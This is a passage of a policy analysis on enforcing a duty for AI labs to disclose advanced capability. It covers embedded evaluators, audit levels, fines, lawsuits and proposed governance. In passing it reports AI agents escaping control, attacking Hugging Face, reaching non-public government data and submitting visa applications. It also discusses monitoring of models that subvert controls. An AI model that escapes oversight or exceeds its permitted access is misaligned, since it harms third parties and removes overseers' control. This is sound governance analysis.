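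Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). NDTV reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic is also setting up two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

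OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organizations, each with its own task:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the lab rewards its successes. It also intends to test OpenAI's monitoring.
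- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily, but he thought the program plainly fell short of the pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

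In March, evaluators working under the terms METR has at Anthropic would probably hear about the hypothetical lab's new model within days, because they sit with the risk assessors who would have to examine it. Apollo's access at OpenAI covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If the hypothetical lab had signed similar terms in January, they might not cover the new model. METR's assignment at OpenAI would be more useful here, since a lab's largest training run is a likely source of its most capable model.

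None of the published terms appears to cover whether a lab has built AGI. They mostly concern whether models misbehave and whether the lab would notice. Evaluators could spend months studying an extraordinarily capable model that behaved well and find nothing they were assigned to report. Their contracts would have to include the capability thresholds for their work to help enforce a disclosure duty.

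### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit should give. Several coauthors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain work if labs took the paper's advice, but the paper gives an unusually frank account of what each kind of audit cannot detect. The cost figures are the paper's loose estimates. The last column applies the audits' limits to the hypothetical lab.

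| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Main evidence | Would it find an unreported model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of one system, plus the lab's written statements | No |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Internal documents, samples of logs, computing records, interviews | Not if the lab concealed it |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | All models, full computing accounts, any relevant employee | Probably, if its training run was large |
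| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Very likely, even if the run was fairly small |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Either would probably be enough to check the lab's claim to the $35 billion, but neither can be relied on to find a training run that the lab has deliberately hidden. Auditors at level 2 assume that the systems they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. If the hypothetical lab listed 200 internal versions of its models and auditors tested 20 at random, they would have a 10 percent chance of picking the one that mattered, and no chance if the lab had left it off the list.

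Reaching level 3 depends largely on compute accounting, or tracking how a lab uses all its computing power. Suppose the hypothetical lab has 300,000 chips, which gives it 216 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for 214 million, the gap is too small to hide a major training run. If they account for only 140 million, the missing 76 million would be enough to run 100,000 chips all month, as the lab did to train its new model. The gap might also come from bad bookkeeping, which Brundage and colleagues think should interest auditors too. Auditors could compare the lab's totals with the cloud supplier's billing records.

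Auditors would not find the 1 March test through compute accounting, because the test used about 1/9,000 as many chip-hours as the training run. But once they know that the lab trained a large model, they can ask for the model and run the test themselves. They would need a harness at least as good as the lab's, or the model might fail a test that it passed at the lab.

A lab can also refuse to answer. The paper recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. If the hypothetical lab refused to discuss its unexplained chip-hours, the auditors would report that they could not rule out an undisclosed model. That would give a regulator good grounds to investigate, though it wouldn't prove that the lab had crossed a threshold.

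In January 2026 the paper described level 3 as at least very difficult and level 4 as infeasible. It said that with prompt investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level 1. METR's work at Anthropic has features of the higher levels, such as a continuing presence, but METR does not have the authority to examine everything, as it would at level 3.

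The price is a minor obstacle, since $7 million a year would be 0.01% of the hypothetical lab's $70 billion run rate. Labs will worry much more about what the auditors might learn and whom they might tell.

### Who picks, pays and edits

Labs currently choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that embarrasses a lab may not be invited back, and that risk can influence an unpaid nonprofit as much as a paid contractor. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry, though it accepted the credits. It wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that it worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stood by its conclusions.

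METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety in its pilot, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should see. One reader commented that, according to METR's footnotes, companies could leave the process silently at any time. If so, publishing a list of participants at the start would let outsiders see who had dropped out.

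Paid evaluators have more familiar conflicts of interest. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it presumably wants to keep selling services with Anthropic.

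Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He takes the refusal as a sign of good motives, but thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. An assessor that a lab has tried to buy could easily wonder whether the lab might make another offer.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in a company they audit. They also want auditors to avoid relying too heavily on one client. In other industries the usual limit is 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. That limit would be hard to meet with so few frontier labs. An auditor with five labs as equal clients and no other work would get 20 percent of its fees from each. At level 3 they require the auditor's pay to come from someone other than the lab, which could mean a levy on the industry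 or a government fund.

Even a well-paid, independent evaluator may be unable to publish its findings. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result and that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

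The labs then negotiated over similar rights for embedded evaluators. Both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its talks, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. Under the terms Anthropic announced ten days later, it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

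These terms protect findings about safety fairly well. They are much less clear about the most important fact here, the hypothetical lab's success on 1 March, which is confidential and isn't obviously a risk, an incident or a practice. A lab that wanted to wait until September could say it was protecting its product plans, and the contract might allow a redaction on those grounds. An evaluator can help enforce a disclosure duty only if its contract bars the lab from redacting the crossing of a threshold, or if the evaluator can report the crossing to a regulator without the lab's permission.

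### When the partner claims confidentiality

The lab might also refuse a request because the information belongs to its partner. The hypothetical lab could give this reason for withholding the contract's definition of the milestone, the notice of 3 March and any tests the partner's engineers ran. A partner is often a customer too, so a lab that excludes customer data, as Anthropic does, could try to exclude the partner's early use of the new model. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property, according to UA.News, and it would probably argue that this includes a partner's trade secrets.

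The claim's success would depend largely on the evaluator's legal position. The usual exception for disclosures required by law would not help an evaluator the lab invited voluntarily, because no law requires the lab to show that evaluator its documents. An auditor with statutory powers could insist on seeing them. The lab and its partner could avoid the problem by naming outside evaluators as permitted recipients in their agreement, but they would leave that clause out if both had something to hide.

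Auditors could sometimes work around the secrecy. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which a small "clean team" studies a competitor's confidential information in an isolated setting and takes no part in decisions that could exploit it. Auditors may not need the partner's papers, because the hypothetical lab holds the model and they can test it against a public threshold without knowing what the contract says. They would need the contract only to establish whether the lab gave its partner and the regulator different accounts.

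### Two California bills

Scott Singer and colleagues write in their Carnegie report on SB 53 that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Two bills from the legislature's 2025–26 session address who would do this work. Neither governed the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn 2026, because ordinary bills from that year take effect in January 2027 at the earliest.

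SB 813 would create state-approved private verification bodies. An early draft let the attorney general designate bodies to certify AI models and applications. A developer with a certificate would gain a defense against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Later drafts call the bodies independent verification organizations. Each lab could choose among the approved verifiers, so it would have a reason to pick the most lenient. The state could discourage this by withdrawing approval from verifiers with low standards.

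A verifier under SB 813 would check whether a lab controls its risks adequately, not whether it has built AGI. But a verifier could make prompt reporting of listed thresholds a condition of certification, and inspect the lab's computing records to see whether it complied. If the hypothetical lab wanted the certificate, it would then have a reason not to keep quiet in March.

AB 1405 would require auditors to enroll with a state agency before carrying out AI audits required by state law. The agency would publish information about the auditors and take complaints of misconduct. The bill would also restrict auditors from going to work for a company they have recently audited. These rules would help outsiders spot conflicts of interest, but enrollment would not show that an auditor was competent to test a frontier model.

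As drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would also have had little effect on frontier labs. It applies to audits that a California statute requires, and SB 53 doesn't require one. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but AB 1405 wouldn't cover audits required by another state's law. METR could therefore keep working inside Anthropic without enrolling, and so could a less experienced evaluator with closer ties to the lab.

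## What silence costs, and who can impose the cost

Even if an auditor or an engineer exposed a hidden model, the lab might still have gained by hiding it. A penalty deters silence only if p × S > G, where p is the chance that the lab is caught and punished, S is the penalty, and G is the lab's gain from silence. If silence is worth $100 and the lab has a one in four chance of paying the penalty, the penalty must be more than $400.

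### The maximum fines

The fines below show how much legislatures have been willing to charge for missing other reports, though none would apply to silence about AGI alone. The last column shows how long the hypothetical lab would take to bring in each maximum fine as revenue, at its run rate of $70 billion a year, or about $133,000 a minute.

| Law | First violation | Later violations | Who can seek the fine | The lab's revenue time |
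|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | State attorney general | 7.5 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million | State attorney general | 7.5 minutes, then 22.5 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | State attorney general | 7.5 minutes, then 22.5 |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | European Commission | About 11 days |

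The California figure comes from the text of the act in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). The other figures come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* and the European Commission's *Article 101*.

California and New York considered larger fines. A California Legislature analysis shows that SB 53's maximum fine was cut from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The larger fines would not have worried the hypothetical lab much either, since it takes in $30 million of revenue in less than four hours.

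Under California's vetoed SB 1047, fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Fines would therefore have grown as models took more computing to train. The hypothetical lab used 216 million chip-hours to train its new model, which cost about $650 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The maximum fines would have been about $65 million for a first violation and $194 million for later ones.

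The maximum fine depends on how a court counts violations. SB 53 sets its maximum "per violation" but doesn't specify whether each day a report is late counts as a separate violation. If a court counted each of the 184 days between the test and the release, California's maximum would rise to $184 million. Illinois fines a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its ownership statement or correct false information in it. Since Illinois legislators wrote a daily fine there but not for missed incident reports, a lab could argue that they meant a missed report to count as one violation.

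### Two chances in three

Suppose the hypothetical partner persuades the lab to treat the 1 March result as provisional until the September release, and so delays its $35 billion payment by six months. At an 8 percent annual cost of capital, the partner saves $35 billion × 0.08 × 0.5, or $1.4 billion. The largest EU fine on the lab would be 3 percent of $70 billion, or $2.1 billion. If that fine fell on the partner, the chance of being fined would have to exceed two in three (1.4/2.1) to deter the delay.

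That is a very high bar, because the audits available in 2026 could not reliably find a model that a lab had deliberately hidden. The Commission also has to consider the gravity and duration of a violation, hear the company's side, and defend the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can reduce or cancel it. If there were a 30 percent chance of discovery, a 50 percent chance of the fine surviving, and a final fine of half the maximum, the expected cost would be about $158 million, a ninth of the gain.

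The maximum fine could also be much lower than $2.1 billion, because it is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, not the current run rate. If a fast-growing lab took in only $35 billion that year, its maximum fine would be $1.05 billion. Even if the lab were certain to be fined, the fine would not outweigh a gain of $1.4 billion.

The fine also falls on the wrong company, because the lab would pay it and the partner would bear only 27 percent, or $567 million, through its stake. The partner would also bear 27 percent of the lab's cost from receiving the money late, and that share would be about $378 million if the lab has the same cost of capital as the partner. Even if the Commission were certain to impose the full $2.1 billion, the partner would still be about $455 million better off.

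The lab needs its own reason to cooperate, because a late payment only moves money from the lab to the partner. The partner might offer cheaper computing in return. But the lab might fear what a regulator would do with the news. If the new model will add $4 billion a month in revenue, and a report has a 20 percent chance of delaying the release by three months, staying silent saves the lab an expected $2.4 billion, which is more than the largest EU fine.

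The partner's own revenue may not count toward the fine. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, which the law firm Freshfields reads as the turnover of the whole group. On that reading, if the hypothetical partner controlled the lab and had $500 billion of revenue, the maximum fine would rise to about $17 billion. But a 27 percent stake usually doesn't make two companies a group, unless the holder has control in some other way.

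A better fine would depend on the gain. US insider-trading law lets the SEC seek a penalty of up to three times the profit a trader made or the loss the trader avoided. If a regulator could fine whoever benefited from the silence three times the benefit, the expected fine would exceed the benefit whenever the chance of punishment was above one in three, however large the deal. The regulator would need to estimate that benefit, which is fairly easy if it came from delaying a payment but very hard if it came from avoiding a pause.

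A legislature could also reduce what a lab gains by staying silent. If the law guaranteed that a report alone would not delay a release, the hypothetical lab would lose most of its $2.4 billion incentive to hide the model, and a modest fine might be enough. The guarantee would take away some of the regulator's power to act on early warnings, so it would need an exception for serious danger, and labs would worry about how broadly officials would interpret that exception.

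### Sanctions other than fines

Governments have stronger sanctions than fines, although several different bodies hold them and they are mostly designed for other purposes.

| Sanction | Who can impose it today | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or surrender of profits | Courts, when a state attorney general sues under consumer-protection or nuisance law | The state must show deception, unfairness or harm |
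| Blocked or withdrawn release | The European Commission can request it and fine a lab that refuses | It does little about in-house use |
| Loss of federal contracts | Federal agencies | No rule covers an undisclosed capability |
| Personal liability | Courts, mainly for fraud or deception | The state frontier laws fine only the company |
| Penalty on the partner | Nobody, under the frontier AI laws | The partner has no reporting duty to break |

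A court order could force the lab to disclose the model, which a fine alone would not do. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422 (Violations)* (2026), let the attorney general seek such an order. The current section on violations lists only fines. California's penalty section for SB 53 doesn't mention court orders either, but the state's Unfair Competition Law allows them against unlawful business practices, and a breach of SB 53 might count as one.

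Disgorgement, the surrender of profits, works well alongside a fine but poorly on its own. If the worst outcome for the partner is handing back $1.4 billion, it may as well take the chance, because it would be no worse off than if it had paid on time. A $2.1 billion fine alone would deter the partner only if the chance of punishment were at least 67 percent. Adding disgorgement would raise the total at risk to $3.5 billion and lower the necessary chance to 40 percent.

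Blocking a release could cost the hypothetical lab $4 billion a month. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A lab that refuses faces the Article 101 fine, so it might keep selling a very profitable model and accept the fine, though the Commission could presumably fine it again. No American regulator has a comparable general power, though several federal bills would create one. Illinois law comes close in its wording. From January 2027, it bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current ownership statement on file. But the daily fines for ignoring this would total only $184,000 over the hypothetical lab's six months.

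The threat of blocking a release is useful only if a lab can avoid the block by reporting. If regulators were as likely to delay a reported model as a hidden one, the threat would give the lab another reason to hide its model.

Federal agencies can bar a dishonest contractor from new contracts, usually for up to three years. If the lab earned 2 percent of its revenue from federal contracts, it would risk $1.4 billion a year, the same amount the partner saves. But an agency that relied on the lab's models would be reluctant to give them up, and it might not want foreign governments to know what those models can do.

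Personal liability matters because a company's shareholders pay its fines. In June 2026 Florida sued Sam Altman as well as OpenAI, claiming that the company had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, a product already on sale (Fortune, 2026). The complaint seeks up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages and surrender of profits (PPC Land, 2026). To reach executives who hid an unreleased model, a law could require them to personally sign the lab's monthly statement that no model had passed a threshold. If that statement went to a federal agency, a knowing lie could bring up to five years in prison under existing federal law. That law would not normally cover a report to California.

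### The enforcement record

The first well-known complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the act took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

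OpenAI denied any violation. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not seem ambiguous to him.

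California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine or lawsuit over the complaint appears to have become public since. That could mean the state found no breach, chose other priorities, or is still looking, so it is weak evidence about whether OpenAI complied. The episode does show how a lab under a disclosure duty based on its own framework could defend itself by arguing over what the framework means. SB 53 also excuses a misleading statement about risk if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

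California has since brought a much larger case under older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The older laws probably suited the state better because they let it seek more than a fine. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from risky practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

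The state also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. But courts sometimes count each misled customer as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. A lab that made false public claims about its models could therefore pay far more than SB 53's maximum, but a lab that said nothing would be much harder to sue.

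OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the state, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that every major lab faces the same problem. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

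Still, California sued only four months after the attack, which is quick for a case of this kind, even though the state had a financial reason to be lenient. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. The suit suggests that a large lab cannot count on its economic importance to protect it, at least after a public scandal.

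The case is less encouraging about how officials would discover a hidden capability. OpenAI says it realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face, a victim of the attack, told it what had happened. If the hypothetical lab's model only writes excellent code inside a data center, there will be no victim to alert anyone.

OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, and one of the breaches involved a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. If OpenAI did not know until mid-July that its agents were escaping, Australia must have waited at least two weeks to hear from the company. Here too, a regulator that wanted to punish the delay would have to establish when OpenAI learned of the breaches, and OpenAI holds most of the relevant records. A disclosure deadline that starts when a lab discovers a problem also rewards poor monitoring,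 so it should start when the lab reasonably ought to have known.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a lab that ignores a formal request for information or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. An official could ask the hypothetical lab for the highest score any of its models had reached on a named test. The lab would then have to answer truthfully, refuse openly or risk a fine of up to $2.1 billion, even though it had no duty to volunteer the result. However, the request must serve the Commission's supervision of the act, and the lab could argue that the act doesn't cover a model it never meant to sell in Europe. The Commission has had the power to fine model developers only since August 2026 and does not appear to have used it publicly yet.

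### DuPont and the chemical it did not report

The chemical industry has had a comparable reporting duty for decades. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately. DuPont, which used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, had data in 1981 showing that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. It later found the chemical in drinking water near its West Virginia plant. The EPA accused DuPont of failing to report such findings for about two decades.

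DuPont settled in December 2005, without admitting liability, for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million in environmental projects. The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental statute. The settlement equaled about five hours of DuPont's revenue. That is a weak deterrent, but relative to the company's size it is much heavier than $1 million would be for the hypothetical lab.

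The EPA learned of the records from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for a farmer whose cattle were dying. He had obtained DuPont's documents in a lawsuit and sent evidence to the agency in 2001. Private lawsuits also cost the company far more than the government did. In 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,500 injury claims, roughly 40 times the EPA settlement. The New York and Illinois AI laws expressly rule out private lawsuits over breaches, and in California only the attorney general can recover the fine. People injured by a lab's model could still sue under other laws, but people who only wanted information about it could not.

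The DuPont comparison has limits. PFOA stays in blood and water for years, so outsiders could measure it long after DuPont had stopped talking, but a capable model leaves no such trace outside the lab. DuPont's data concerned a possible injury, whereas passing a threshold on a test of general ability may injure nobody. A penalty imposed more than 20 years after the first missed report would also be almost useless for AI, where the news is most valuable in the first few months. The case is good evidence that a company may ignore a clear reporting duty when the fine is small and discovery is unlikely, but weaker evidence of how a lab would behave if a regulator could check every quarter.

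### Compelled speech

A lab would probably argue that a duty to disclose AGI violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts more readily uphold rules that require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their products. The Supreme Court set out that standard in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising.

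"We have built AGI" is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule that required companies to say so if they had not found their products free of minerals that funded war in central Africa. The court thought this forced companies to condemn their own goods. A lab could make a similar objection to having to use a label that half its researchers reject.

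Confidential reporting would not necessarily avoid the problem. In August 2024 the appeals court that covers California blocked a state requirement that online companies write reports, available to the attorney general, assessing whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The following month it blocked a requirement that social-media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Both times the court objected to making companies give opinions on controversial subjects.

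Under these rulings, a duty to report when a model crosses listed thresholds is easier to defend than a duty to declare AGI. A report that a model scored 99.9 percent on a named test with a named harness contains no opinion and resembles the measurements that governments require from carmakers and drug companies. The lab would probably have a fairly weak argument that reporting a score amounts to a warning because the state chose the list for scores it considers ominous. Requiring the lab to explain how dangerous the model is would be legally riskier, and the risk summaries that SB 53 already requires may be more vulnerable to a challenge than a plain score.

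### Trade secrets

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A rival could copy training data but would learn much less from a test score. A detailed description of the lab's own harness might give away valuable work, but the lab could share that description with the regulator in confidence and publish only the score.

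Past cases support both sides. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may owe compensation if it publishes data it had promised to keep secret. The Court rejected Monsanto's claim for data it submitted after the law had warned that the EPA might release it. In 2002, however, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to report ingredients the state could then publish. A disclosure duty would be safest if it stated from the start what the regulator would publish.

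SB 53 lets a lab redact trade secrets from documents it publishes if it describes the type of redaction, justifies it, and keeps the full version for five years. The retained copy would help an investigator later. But a lab can redact before any dispute over the redaction is settled, so under a similar rule the hypothetical lab might remove the score itself and delay the dispute until after 1 September.

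### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law could also override a state duty. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress, a court or an agency with the right authority.

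The Federal Communications Commission considered using its powers to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected in December 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). Because its main job is communications, the agency probably cannot override state laws on AI development without a clearer instruction from Congress.

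Congress could override state disclosure laws with one sentence in a bill. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Representative Trahan was reworking would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues, so states could keep a stronger duty or larger fines. A bill that replaced all state rules with a voluntary program would leave no disclosure duty to enforce.

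SB 53 also contains an exception that a lab might use without help from Congress. The act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the hypothetical lab gave a defense agency early access to its model under a contract that forbade telling anyone about it, the lab could argue that it no longer owed California a report. A new state duty should therefore require the lab at least to give notice that it is relying on such a contract.

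Neither Congress nor the First Amendment can remove the EU's fine, although the US government could press the EU not to impose it. A lab could avoid the fine only by keeping its models out of Europe, which would cost most large labs far more.

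## Governance structures that have been proposed

Companies, legislators and campaigners have proposed about a dozen governance structures that could administer a duty to disclose AGI. Most aim to prevent accidents, so few mention disclosing capabilities. Five questions help to compare them: who decides that a model has crossed the threshold, what the decider can see, who pays for the work, whether a commercial partner can block or delay it, and what happens if the lab says nothing.

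### Boards and trusts inside the labs

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that sells the models. The attorneys general of Delaware and California chose not to oppose the plan after OpenAI gave them written undertakings. Under those undertakings, the foundation's safety and security committee can order extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' returns.

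The committee mostly sees what management shows it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the safety information that directors get. That is better access than earlier board members had when they learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media. But whether he hears about a new model's abilities still depends on someone classing them as a safety matter, and a model that is only very good at accounting might not qualify.

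The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's success. At the restructuring it held a stake of about 26 percent in the company, worth roughly $130 billion. If bad news cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, the stake would lose about $26 billion. Most of the foundation's directors sat on the company's board, although OpenAI promised that at least two of them would be off it within a year. No published agreement gives Microsoft the right to block the committee.

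The committee can stop a release, but the published undertakings don't require it to tell a regulator or the public what a model can do. The attorneys general could act if OpenAI broke its undertakings, but failing to disclose a capable model probably wouldn't break any of them.

Anthropic has a different structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Supporters can fairly say that this removes the conflict of interest that OpenAI's foundation has. The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of some major corporate actions. But they don't run the lab or test its models, and their right to notice doesn't cover a model passing a benchmark.

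The trust could also lose its powers. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In 2024, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the trust might be powerless, partly because Anthropic had not published how large that majority had to be. Amazon and the other strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, so they probably could not use this provision by themselves, if it survived Anthropic's listing. Founders, employees and other voting shareholders would have more influence over such a change, and many of them have most of their wealth in the company.

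### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 moves some checking outside the lab but leaves the lab in charge of it. President Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest commercial partners, did not sign. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

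A task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, leads the group. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027, 17 days before the hypothetical lab's test.

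The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Stan reports that its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defense official, is building a system through which labs would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Those categories don't cover a model that passes a difficult test and does nothing wrong.

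On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on a timetable. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor of model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement relayed by CNA (2026). The statement mentions no penalty for missing these dates.

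Speed is the best argument for this approach. The auditors are due about three months after the signing, while a bill introduced the same day might not have had a hearing by then. Companies can also change the arrangements as they learn what works, without waiting for Congress.

A company can stop complying with a voluntary commitment when compliance becomes expensive. Senator Adam Schiff argues that labs face a collective action problem, because a cautious company risks falling behind less cautious rivals (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), likewise argued that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes, and asked for mandatory audits and government safety standards.

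Both criticisms apply even more strongly to disclosure. If the hypothetical lab had signed the accord, it would choose its auditor and presumably pay for the audit. The auditor might well learn about the new model in March, but the published commitments concern whether models access systems they shouldn't. The auditor would have no duty to tell the task force that the model was unusually capable, so the partner would not need to block anything.

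### Five proposals for a law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal bills. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte introduced in July.

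The table also includes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October and recommendations that California's governor made in November. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the terms of the draft bill, and Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes the recommendations.

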